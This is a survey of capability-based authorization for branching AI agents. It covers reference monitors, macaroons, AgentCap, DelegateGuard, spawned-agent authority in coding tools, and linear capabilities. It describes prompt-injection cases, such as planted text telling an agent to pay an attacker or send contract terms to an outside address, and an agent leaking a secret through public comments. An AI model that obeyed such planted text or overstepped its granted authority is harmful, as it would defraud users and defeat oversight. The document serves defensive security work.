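# Capability-based authorization for AI agents that branch

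## Capabilities, reference monitors and branching agents

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. For example, a program can write to a file only if it holds a capability to write to that file. A program cannot forge a token by guessing or editing data, because the operating system keeps the tokens out of reach or an issuer signs them cryptographically. The idea dates from the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending a payment, changing a file or booking a room.

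Some of these agents branch. An agent that branches continues from a chosen point in its work as several copies, which run at the same time and try different things. Each copy starts with the same memory and instructions and, by default, the same tokens. Each can also make promises that fall due later on behalf of the same person, who has one bank account. It is therefore difficult to decide what each copy should be able to do on its own.

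### From model output to action

A language model only produces text. In a tool-using agent, some of that text follows a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a payment function with a recipient and an amount. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, parses the text and makes the call with credentials that a user or developer gave it beforehand. Nothing outside the agent changes until the runtime makes that call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to execution into stages: a request becomes a goal, the goal a plan, the plan one or more tool calls, and the calls a concrete operation with every parameter filled in. The operation can differ materially from the request. An approval may also cover an earlier version of the operation than the one that runs, and the evidence behind the approval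 may have expired by then.

The model is a poor judge of whether the call should go through, because its input includes text from strangers. A web page or an email may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is called indirect prompt injection. Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that such an attack need not defeat any security check, because the agent already holds valid credentials, often for a whole session, and the attacker only has to redirect it. Filters and better training make the attack less likely to succeed, but they work inside the same reasoning process that the attacker is trying to influence.

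Their remedy moves the decision to authorize a tool call from the model to a separate policy engine. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose. The policy engine checks the proposal against rules that the developer wrote and, if it passes, issues a short-lived signed token. A gateway forwards the call only after verifying the token. In one of their examples, a bank record contains planted text telling the agent to transfer money to the attacker. The policy engine refuses the payment because the recipient appears only in untrusted text, even though the payment may otherwise look like any other. It allows a payment to a recipient whom the user named.

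Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054), and report that no attack succeeded when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They ran each condition only once, so they have no measure of variance. The result also depends on the rules being correct. If a developer marks an untrustworthy source as trusted, the gateway provides no protection.

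### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

An authorizing component needs a record of who may do what. This record can be represented as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each resource, where each cell lists the permitted operations. Unix and Windows store the table by column, so each file carries an access control list naming the users who may read or write it. A capability system stores the table by row, so each program has its own list of capabilities and can reach what is on it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in the design of a hypothetical operating system for running many programs at once, when some machines already had similar addressing structures.

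Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue convincingly in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, as many practitioners have assumed, even though a snapshot of permissions holds the same information in either form. An access list needs a separate system of names, because a program must identify a file before the operating system can check whether the program's user may have it. A capability both identifies the file and grants access to it. Access lists also tend to name user accounts, because programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep every list up to date, whereas a capability system can treat each running instance of a program as a separate subject. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, using a formal model of programs, that the two kinds of system differ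 fundamentally.

How an authorization system treats running instances matters most for agents that branch. If two branches run under one user account, an ordinary access list cannot distinguish between them, but a capability system can give each branch its own tokens.

The case for combining a resource's name with the permission to use it goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy describes the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in an account he calls "nearly true". Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler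 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy considers having the compiler check the file names that users supply, but rejects this because SYSX held other sensitive files and some user might have a legitimate reason to write there. He thinks the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a given file. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file eventually became so complex that Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write them down.

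With capabilities, the compiler holds one token for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output file. Each token both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) illustrates both styles with Unix commands. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to the copying program, which therefore needs access to every file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens the two files and passes the open files to the program, which needs no other access.

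*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", because language models do not distinguish instructions from data. Capabilities limit the damage such a deputy can do, but they do not stop planted text from steering an agent toward the wrong one of two capabilities that it properly holds. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, reports that Rajani and colleagues proved a similar limit, that capabilities cannot prevent all attacks.

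### Permission, authority and attenuation

Capability researchers distinguish permission from authority. A permission is a right to act on something directly, while authority covers every effect that a program can bring about, directly or through others. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, as the system's rules allow, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Karp gives a simpler example in a mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026). A customer has permission to call a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the customer has authority to make that update. Koepe constructs a small program in which an object has permission without authority, because it holds a reference to another object but contains no code that would change it.

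When several branches are at work, the important thing to track is each branch's authority, meaning what it can bring about, and a list of who holds which token can understate this. For example, a branch without a payment token still has authority over the bank account if another branch will pay on request.

Attenuation means passing on a capability that permits no more than one's own, as when a program that can read and write a file gives another program read access only. Suresh and Gao state the condition exactly for their tokens. Suppose a token allows action *a* on resource *r*, for at most *b* calls, until time *e*, and its holder may pass it down a chain of at most *d* further agents. A token derived from it, with the corresponding values *a′*, *r′*, *b′*, *e′* and *d′*, is valid only if

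*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The strict inequality guarantees that every chain of delegation ends. However, the condition compares each derived token only with its source, so two tokens derived from the same source can both satisfy it with *b′* = *b*. Attenuation in this sense does not limit what several recipients can do together.

### The reference monitor

A token has an effect only if something checks it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, Anderson and a panel of specialists proposed building on the reference monitor, a component that every protected action must pass through and that allows or refuses it. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the danger was that a legitimate user would write programs to get at other people's data.

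Any mechanism that implements a reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof. The system must always invoke it; if the system doesn't invoke it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and open to complete testing. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can justify certifying that it works.

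Anderson's report measures GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check during most of the work the operating system did for the user, so the system did not always invoke the check. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several test break-ins had also succeeded.

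The same standard applies to a gateway between an agent and its tools. If the agent can also open a command line where someone has stored the bank password, it can bypass the gateway. Wu and colleagues therefore treat complete coverage as a property of each deployment, which their specification alone does not establish. A second language model that approves the first one's actions fails the size requirement because nobody can test it exhaustively. Even a mechanism that meets all three requirements needs a sound rule. A rule that judges each action separately can approve several actions that are harmful only in combination.

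### Branches, commitments and settlement

A branch is one of several continuations that start from the same agent state, which consists of the conversation so far, the plan, any intermediate results and any tokens the agent holds. The parent is the agent or runtime that starts the branches. Branching resembles the long-established fork instruction, which starts a second process from a running one. In the 1966 design, both processes then shared a single list of capabilities.

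Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a stay in Lisbon for at most €300, and the runtime starts three branches to deal with three hotels. Somebody is running several branches on purpose and wants each to be able to act. This could be called "intentional branching", though that is not an established term.

Delegation to a different agent can look much like branching from the outside. In Suresh and Gao's system, a supervisor agent may pass a token to a worker, and the system binds the new token to that worker. But a worker usually begins with its own instructions and knows the task only from what the supervisor sends, whereas branches share a history. Each branch's record contains the traveller's limit of €300, but it might not show that two other branches contain the same line.

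A retry duplicates an action because communication failed. The runtime sends a payment order, no answer arrives, and it sends the order again. The traveller wants one payment, so the right response is to recognise the second order as a repeat and ignore it. Wu and colleagues built a small store of single-use grants that meets this need. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. If three branches shared such a grant, the fastest would act and the other two would be blocked, which the traveller may or may not have intended.

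Restoring a backup brings back an earlier state of an agent after the original has moved on. The restored agent may hold tokens that the original has already used up, and its record lacks everything that happened since the backup. An operator can cancel the old tokens and let the restored agent apply for new ones. Neither ignoring repeats nor cancelling old tokens suits intentional branching, because every branch is legitimate and current.

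The delay between commitment and settlement adds a further difficulty. A commitment binds the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, to a later effect. Settlement is when that effect occurs, for instance when the money moves. Suppose that on Monday an assistant commits a traveller to a €200 hotel room, payable on arrival, on terms that charge the full price even if the guest doesn't come. Settlement happens on Friday, when the hotel charges the card. Until then, the traveller's bank balance doesn't reflect the €200 they will owe.

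Suppose two branches each book such a room. Each booking is within the €300 limit and neither changes the balance, but on Friday the traveller owes €400. Revoking the branches' tokens on Thursday would not help, because both hotels already have their agreements.

The parent could split the €300 among the branches before they start. It could give every branch a copy of the full authority and rely on some other safeguard against overspending. Or it could keep the authority, either directly or through a ledger that acts for it, and release enough for one commitment at a time. "Parent escrow" describes this last arrangement, though again it is not a fixed term. The name comes from ordinary escrow, in which a third party holds a buyer's money until the sale goes through.

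## Ordinary capabilities and what copying does to them

A program that holds an ordinary capability can give a copy to another program and keep its own. Capability systems allow this on purpose. If Alice wants Bob to read one of her files, she gives him a token for that file, and no administrator has to create an account for Bob or edit a central list. Sharing access without an administrator matters even more for programs that run for only a few seconds, because no administrator could register them in time.

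*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes credentials that let any holder make a narrower one without contacting the service that issued the original. In the paper's example, someone keeps a private photograph at one online service and wants to email a link that works only for members of a group at another, unrelated service. At the time, this was possible only if one company ran both services or the two had built a special connection. An intermediary could forward every request or ask the photo service for a new, narrower credential each time, but both methods add delay and overhead.

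### A token that any holder can narrow

A macaroon is a bearer credential, which means that whoever presents it can use it. It consists of a list of messages and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the tag, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose a storage service has a secret key *K* and wants to grant access to all its blocks of data. It picks a random number *n* and computes

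*t₀* = HMAC(*K*, *n*).

The token consists of *n* and *t₀*. Its holder now wants a colleague to have access only to blocks 100 to 500. The holder adds that restriction to the list and computes a new tag, using the old tag as the key:

*t₁* = HMAC(*t₀*, "block in 100–500").

The colleague receives *n*, the restriction and *t₁*, but not *t₀*. The colleague can then make a read-only version for someone else in the same way:

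*t₂* = HMAC(*t₁*, "operation = read").

When someone presents this last token, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the three tags in order and compares the final one with the tag on the token. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. Someone who has only the last token cannot widen it by removing "operation = read", because the shorter list needs the tag *t₁*, which can't be computed from *t₂*. Any holder can narrow the token by adding a restriction, because that requires only the tag they already have.

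A restriction can also require evidence from another service, for example that the user has logged in as Bob. Whoever adds the restriction chooses a fresh key and encrypts it separately for the login service and the storage service. The login service checks that the user is Bob and uses the key to sign a second, short-lived macaroon, which Bob presents together with the first. The storage service needs no relationship with the login service and doesn't learn Bob's name.

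These operations take little computation. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with the public-key method RSA took 458. The main drawback is that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires *K*, and anyone who knows *K* can rewrite the restrictions.

The holder of a macaroon can pass it on without adding any restriction. The recipient can then act on the holder's behalf with the same authority, as the blog Hacking Distributed (2014) explains. Restricting a macaroon to one network address or one logged-in user makes a stolen copy useless to a stranger, but it does little to separate the branches of an agent, which may well run on the same machine for the same user.

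### What AgentCap and DelegateGuard check

Two recent systems apply these ideas to AI agents. In AgentCap, by Suresh and Gao, a policy engine issues tokens and a gateway verifies them. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference monitor for agents that pass subtasks to other agents. Both systems keep authorization decisions outside the language model, and both allow an agent to pass on authority only in the same or a narrower form.

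An AgentCap token names an agent, a session, an action, a resource, a declared purpose, an expiry time and a number of calls. The policy engine issues it only if seven conditions hold:

- The system has not isolated the agent after earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The requested capability is in the developer's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have an acceptable source.
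- The developer has approved the declared purpose for this capability.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any capabilities that this one depends on.
- The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call, and requires a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for checking the balance. When the agent uses the token for sending money, the gateway checks its signature, its expiry time, the calls remaining, the agent's identity and whether anyone has revoked the token. The gateway also checks that the call matches the action and resource in the token.

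DelegateGuard is more concerned with where data goes. Its grants have the form

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩,

where *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *L* the set of data labels the holder may handle, *O* the permitted operations, *S* the permitted destinations, *d* the remaining depth of delegation and *r* a mark for revocation. In one example, an agent is summarising a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a worker. The first agent may read, transform and transmit the text, create workers, and send data to the user or to an internal store. The worker may only transform the text and transmit it to the user. A planted clause in the contract tells the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The monitor refuses because that address is not among the worker's destinations. It also refuses if the worker tries to create a helper that can reach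 the address.

| Check | AgentCap | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Agent and session must match the token | Agent must be the named holder |
| Purpose | Must be on the developer's list | Must fall within the granted purpose |
| Operation | Must match the token's action and resource | Must be in the granted set |
| Data labels | Sensitive arguments cannot come only from untrusted sources | All labels on the data must be in the granted set |
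| Destination | Covered by the resource and by sensitive arguments such as the recipient | Must be in the granted set |
| Lineage | Every delegation back to the original token must be valid | Every ancestor must be active |
| Budget | Calls must remain | None |

Tran-Truong and colleagues planted an attacker's instructions in 45 simulated tasks and gave the tasks to two small open models. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 tasks and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. This shows that the models needed supervision, but it is a weak test of the monitor, because any correct implementation would block actions that are clearly outside a grant.

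A harder test used 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the agent's existing authority. Three succeeded, all in a code-review task where the worker was allowed to post public comments and used one to publish a secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. A monitor whose rule ignores the content and volume of the data makes the same decision about a harmless message and one that contains a secret. Secrets can therefore leak to any destination that the grant permits and outsiders can see.

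The results also depend on the initial grant. When the grant included one unnecessary outside address, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

### What attenuation bounds

DelegateGuard's rule for passing on authority is a set of subset relations. An agent with a grant *G* can create a child grant *G′* only if *p′* falls within *p* and

*L′* ⊆ *L*, *O′* ⊆ *O*, *S′* ⊆ *S* and *d′* < *d*.

The general idea is simpler to state with one set. Let *A*(*c*) be the set of actions that a capability *c* permits. Attenuation requires

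*A*(*c′*) ⊆ *A*(*c*)

for every capability *c′* that someone derives from *c*. Adding a restriction to a macaroon satisfies this automatically, because a request must then meet one more condition.

It follows that the set for every descendant lies inside the set for the original capability, and so does the union of all those sets. If the original capability permits payments to two hotels, a thousand descendants cannot use it to pay a third, even if they pool their tokens. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows how many descendants there are.

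*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to chains of delegation that start with a person. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the sets of capabilities along its chain. Tallam argues from the structure of the design, without a formal proof, that this limits even a compromised agent. But an agent's siblings are not on its chain, so what they have spent does not affect its authority.

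Copying an agent along with its permissions doesn't add to the set of permitted actions, but it can increase total spending. If an agent with a $1,000 budget branches into two and each copy keeps the full budget, together they can spend $2,000.

The effect of a spending limit therefore depends on what the check counts. If a macaroon carries the restriction "amount at most $1,000" and the service checks each request against it separately, even one holder can make ten payments of $1,000. If the service instead kept a running total for each holder, no single holder could spend more than $1,000, but a group of holders still could.

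Suppose an agent with a limit of $1,000 creates three children with the same limit, and each child creates three more. There are now 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 holders. If the service keeps a separate total for each, they can spend 13 × $1,000 = $13,000 between them. Every payment passes the check, and every capability satisfies the subset relation. More generally, if each holder creates *k* children (with *k* greater than 1) over *m* generations, the number of holders is

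*N* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *kᵐ* = (*kᵐ⁺¹* − 1)/(*k* − 1),

and the group can spend *N* times the limit. A fourth generation in the example would bring the number of holders to 40 and the possible spending to $40,000. Limiting the depth of delegation does not limit the number of children at each step. An agent that can delegate only once could still create a hundred children.

Giving the children smaller limits helps less than one might expect. If each child receives half of its parent's limit, the total is

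$1,000 + 3 × $500 + 9 × $250 = $4,750.

If each receives a third, every generation can spend $1,000 and the total is $3,000. The total still exceeds $1,000 because the parent keeps its full limit after passing part of it on. To hold the group to $1,000, a system has to either charge every payment to a shared ledger or reduce the parent's limit by whatever it gives away, which requires tokens that nobody can duplicate.

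Suresh and Gao's budget rule compares each child only with its parent. The gateway uses a record of the parent's limits from the time of delegation, so a parent with a budget of one call could apparently give one call to each of three children.

When an agent branches, an exact duplicate of a token may be safer than a derived one. If the gateway counts calls by the token's identifier, two branches that inherit a one-call token from before the split share a single count, and only one of them can pay. If each branch instead derives or requests its own token after the split, each token has its own count, so a one-call limit can allow several payments.

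### Which rights survive copying

Copying a right is harmless when many uses have the same effect as one. A thousand branches can read a public file without changing it or taking anything from each other. Some writes are also safe to repeat. If three branches mark the same task as finished, the result is the same as if one had. This doesn't hold when the branches write different values.

Reading a confidential file is less clear-cut. The file stays the same, but each additional reader could leak its contents. Restricting where agents can send data helps, because a child can't send the contents anywhere its parent couldn't. The number of readers then matters less than whether outsiders can see any permitted destination.

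Rights to spend money, send messages or book rooms cannot safely be copied, because each copy can use them and the effects add up, as with the traveller's two hotel bookings. Reading can cause the same problem if a service charges for each request.

Repeating a one-time act, such as redeeming a voucher or accepting an offer, is either an error or a second commitment. The single-use grants of Wu and colleagues are safe to copy in the sense that only one attempt can succeed, because the store records each grant's use. If two services kept separate records, each could accept the same grant once.

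### How revocation reaches copies

The person who revokes a capability usually doesn't know where all the copies are, but revocation still works if each use depends on something that person controls. With macaroons, the service can keep each secret key in a database. Deleting a key disables every token derived from it, including tokens that holders made without telling the service. The service can also set short expiry times, or require fresh proof from another service that the permission still stands. If many tokens require the same proof, withholding it disables all of them, so a user who logs out once can end access at several services.

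AgentCap checks every step of the chain for revocation each time an agent presents a token it received from another agent. DelegateGuard marks a capability and all its descendants as revoked. Revocation matters for agents because a worker may still be queued when someone cancels the task, and start afterwards. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five such cases. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five workers to transmit their data because the destinations were still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused all five.

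If three branches hold copies of the same token, revoking one copy revokes them all, so an operator who sees one branch behaving oddly can only stop all three. Deriving a separate token for each branch, even with identical rights, is better because the operator can then revoke one branch and its descendants and leave the others running. However, separate tokens may also have separate budgets, as in AgentCap.

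### Spawned agents in Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how authority spreads in three programs that let language models work on a computer: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. All three can start additional agents to handle parts of a task.

The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for groups of participants that could bring it about, but only if every member took part. A participant could be the main agent, a spawned agent, the human user or a second model that reviews requests. The researchers examined the source code of fixed versions of each program, ran tests in simulated environments and repeated the analysis for 13 configurations.

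Each participant *p* receives the score

*a*(*p*) = (1/599) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x*, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest such group that includes *p*. An outcome counts 1 if the participant can achieve it alone, ½ if it needs one other participant, and 0 if it cannot contribute. In Codex's "Ask" mode, for example, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. Its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

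| Program and mode | Main agent | Spawned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by user or reviewing model | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 0.896 | 0.896 for every type |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo (few approvals) | 0.916 | Generalist 0.916, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |

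In Codex, a spawned agent inherits the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so it can do alone whatever the main agent can. In OpenCode, even the Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, can achieve all 537 outcomes available to the main agent. Gemini CLI limits some of its agents. Its Generalist matches the main agent, but its Investigator has only tools for reading and searching, and its CLI Help agent can only consult documentation.

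Chen and colleagues call full or partial copying of authority "replication" and distinguish it from "separation", where another participant must agree. Replication leaves the main agent's score unchanged, however many agents it starts, but separation lowers it. When the researchers switched on a reviewing model in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, the main agent's score fell from 0.916 to 0.468. Adding agents therefore provides no check on a system unless some actions require more than one of them.

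OpenCode's individual permissions also depart from attenuation. In Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary editing tool on most files, but it can start a child that can. The Explore agent can read a project's credentials file directly, whereas the main agent needs the user's approval to read it with the same tool. Despite these differences in permission, the agents have equal authority, and so equal scores, because the main agent can achieve the same outcomes through its command line.

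The scores describe only what is possible in particular versions of the programs. They ignore how likely or harmful each outcome is and weight all outcomes equally. A required reviewer counts as a full participant even if they approve everything. If the researchers missed a way of achieving an outcome, a participant's true score could be higher or lower than reported. The spawned agents received tasks from a parent, whereas branches continue from a shared state, so the results are only indirect evidence about branching.

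For spending, the measure's most important limit is that it counts which outcomes an agent can achieve, but not how often. A Codex agent that starts 12 others keeps its score of 0.764, and each of the 12 gets the same score. The proportion of outcomes the whole system can achieve doesn't change either. If each of the 13 agents could spend $1,000, the total would rise from $1,000 to $13,000, but all of these numbers would stay the same.

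## Linear capabilities, which can be moved but not duplicated

A linear capability is a token that its holder can hand over or divide but never duplicate. A holder who hands it over no longer has it, as with a banknote. If a parent agent gives its only $1,000 token to a child, the two can still spend only $1,000 in total. The same limit would apply to the family of 13 agents in the earlier example. The name comes from linear logic, which the French logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987.

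### Assumptions that run out

Write Γ ⊢ *B* for "*B* follows from the list of assumptions Γ". Ordinary logic has two rules for adjusting the list:

- Contraction: if Γ, *A*, *A* ⊢ *B*, then Γ, *A* ⊢ *B*. One copy of an assumption does the work of two.
- Weakening: if Γ ⊢ *B*, then Γ, *A* ⊢ *B*. An assumption can go unused.

Contraction and weakening are harmless for facts, because a fact stays true however often someone relies on it, but they give wrong results for things that run out. Suppose a voucher *V* buys one night at either of two hotels, so that *V* ⊢ *H₁* and *V* ⊢ *H₂*. Ordinary logic then lets us conclude that *V* buys a night at both. Linear logic removes both rules, so a proof must use each assumption exactly once, and the voucher buys only one night. Girard wrote !*A* for an assumption that a proof may copy or ignore freely. The right to read a public file would carry that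 mark, but the right to spend €300 would not.

Programming languages adopt these rules through types. A type is a label that fixes what a program may do with a value, and a type checker examines these labels before the program runs. According to *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a linear type system requires the program to use each value exactly once. An affine type system lets the program discard a value but not duplicate it, so it keeps weakening and gives up only contraction.

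An affine capability is enough for a spending limit, because a branch that discards its budget spends less than it could have. It is not enough for an obligation such as paying a hotel, because the traveller still owes the money if a branch discards the duty to pay.

### Having both, or having a choice

Ordinary logic has a single "and", but once assumptions run out, there are two different things it could mean. Linear logic writes them ⊗ and &, and gives each its own rule:

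- If Γ ⊢ *A* and Δ ⊢ *B*, then Γ, Δ ⊢ *A* ⊗ *B*.
- If Γ ⊢ *A* and Γ ⊢ *B*, then Γ ⊢ *A* & *B*.

*A* ⊗ *B* means having both *A* and *B*. It takes the resources for *A* plus the resources for *B*, so two nights require two vouchers. *A* & *B* means having a choice between *A* and *B*, which the recipient makes. A single set of resources is enough because only the chosen option uses it, so one voucher gives *H₁* & *H₂* but not *H₁* ⊗ *H₂*.

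Branches can be alternatives or parts of the same task. If three branches compare hotels for the same night, the traveller wants only one room, so each branch can plan with the full €300. If they arrange a room, a train and a museum visit for the same trip, the traveller wants all three, so the €300 has to cover the total. The runtime may start the branches the same way in both cases, so somebody has to specify which case applies.

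Jia and colleagues show both patterns in a small program where a client and a server exchange messages. After a message arrives, the server either repeats its routine or closes the connection. The code for each possibility may use up the same capability for the channel, since only one will run. The client and the server run in parallel, so each has its own capability and uses up only that one.

In linear logic, & means that somebody picks one option before anything is used up, and the other option never happens. This is harder to guarantee for agents because their branches run at the same time, and any of them might accept an offer before anyone has picked. The three hotel branches are therefore a choice only if none of them can bind the traveller until one is picked; otherwise, the traveller could end up with three rooms.

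### Moves in Rust

Rust is a widely used programming language whose compiler enforces affine rules. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities*, give this example of a program that it rejects:

```
let mut buf = vec![0u8; 4096];
drop(buf);
buf.copy_from_slice(&inp);
```

The first line reserves 4,096 bytes of memory and makes `buf` their owner. The second moves ownership to the function `drop`, which releases the memory. After this move, the program can no longer use `buf`, so the compiler rejects the third line, which would have written to memory that might already be in use for something else. The check happens at compile time, so it adds no work when the program runs.

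*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies the same rule to the money agents spend on language model calls. Its `Budget` is a Rust value that has no copy operation. Spending consumes the old budget and returns what is left, and passing part of a budget to another agent also consumes the original. Khan chose affine types because a lost budget can only lead to underspending. Move, a language designed for digital assets, can require a program to deal with every asset before it ends, but it needs its own virtual machine for this.

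Khan collected 110 public reports of missing or failed budget controls from 21 projects, 63 of them confirmed incidents. He classed 11 as failures in which one agent delegates work to several others, though two raters agreed only moderately on such classes. A typical such fault is a race, in which several agents check the balance before any has deducted its spending. In Khan's test, a careless Python program with this fault exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while the equivalent Rust program didn't compile.

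A Python program that locked its counter properly never exceeded the limit in 30 runs either, so affine types don't give a tighter limit than a well-written counter. They are useful because they protect against badly written counters, but only in code where the budget is visible to the compiler.

### Capstone's operations

A compiler's checks can't protect a program from another program compiled without them. *CAPSTONE* (Yu, Watt and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes putting linear capabilities into the processor. Capstone builds on CHERI, an existing design in which a program can reach memory only through capabilities that the hardware protects from forgery. CHERI's capabilities can be copied, so a program that receives a piece of memory can never be sure that nobody else has access to it. A linear capability in Capstone guarantees its holder exclusive access.

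The processor moves a linear capability by writing it to the new location and setting the old location to zero. It does this on every move, so the system doesn't rely on the program to erase the old copy.

A program can split a linear capability for addresses *b* to *e* at a chosen point *s*. This replaces the original with two capabilities, one for *b* to *s* and another for *s* to *e*. The two ranges don't overlap, so each capability still guarantees exclusive access to its own range.

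A program can also create a revocation capability from a linear capability that it holds. The revocation capability can only be used to take the memory back. It gives no access to the memory, so it can exist alongside the linear capability without making access less exclusive. Suppose program D creates a revocation capability and passes the linear capability to E, which creates its own revocation capability and passes the linear capability on to F. E can take the memory back from F, and D can take it back from both. The older revocation capability always takes precedence, so E can't use its own to undo D's revocation. If D's revocation cancels a linear capability that another program still held, D has to overwrite the memory before reading it, because the other program may have left secrets there.

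Merging is harder than splitting. Suppose D creates a revocation capability for a region and splits the region in two, and someone then joins one half to a neighbouring region that never belonged to D. When D revokes, the processor would have to cancel the joined capability, which would take away the neighbouring memory too. Capstone avoids this by allowing only merges that reverse an earlier split. To merge, a program uses the revocation capability it made before splitting. Khan's budgets can merge freely because cents are interchangeable, but a parent that wanted to take back one branch's share after a merge would have the same problem as D.

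The last operation converts a linear capability into a non-linear one, which programs can copy. No holder of a copy can reverse the conversion. Only someone with an earlier revocation capability can cancel all the copies and recover exclusive access.

Programs can also drop a linear capability, so strictly speaking Capstone's capabilities are affine rather than linear. Yu, Watt and colleagues proved that their design satisfies an abstract model of exclusive access. They haven't built the hardware, but in simulation the additional bookkeeping slowed standard benchmark programs by between 0 and 51%.

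Moving and revoking together would suit a parent that wants to lend a token to one branch and recover it later. However, revoking the token would not undo any promises the branch has already made.

### CapsLock and invalidation on use

Two years later, some of the same researchers gave up the ban on copying. Rust programs often include code that the compiler can't check, such as C libraries, and Yu, Han and colleagues wanted to catch violations of Rust's rules there. With Capstone, every program in any language would need extra instructions to create revocation capabilities and use them before memory accesses. Ordinary machine code also copies addresses constantly, which linear capabilities don't allow.

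CapsLock enforces exclusive access by canceling conflicting capabilities when a program uses one, so capabilities don't have to be unique. A program can derive a new capability from an existing one (borrowing, in Rust's terms), and the processor records which came from which. When a program writes to an address through one capability, the processor invalidates every other capability for that address except the ancestors of the one in use.

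In one CapsLock example, a program creates capability 1, borrows 2 from it and then borrows 3 from 2. Machine code then writes through 2, which invalidates 3. When the program tries to write through 3, the processor reports an error. On an emulated processor, CapsLock passed 99.7% of the built-in tests of the 100 most popular Rust packages, which suggests that it rarely flags working code. It also found eight previously unknown bugs in other packages. It doesn't catch every violation, because Yu, Han and colleagues kept the rule simple enough for hardware.

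Suppose a parent applied this rule to a payment and let three branches each borrow from its capability. The first branch to pay would invalidate the other two branches' borrowed capabilities, but those branches would find out only when they tried to pay, perhaps after an hour of bargaining. CapsLock also treats exact copies of a capability as the same capability, so if the runtime duplicated a branch together with its borrowed capability, both duplicates could go on using it.

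### Capabilities that track a state

Strict linearity is also inconvenient for the holder, because every use consumes the token. A program that writes to a file ten times must get a new token back after each write. Jia and colleagues let the programmer decide which operations consume a capability. In their extension of the language Scala, writing to a file requires but does not consume a capability that shows the file is open. Closing the file revokes that capability and returns one that shows the file is closed, so the compiler rejects any later attempt to write.

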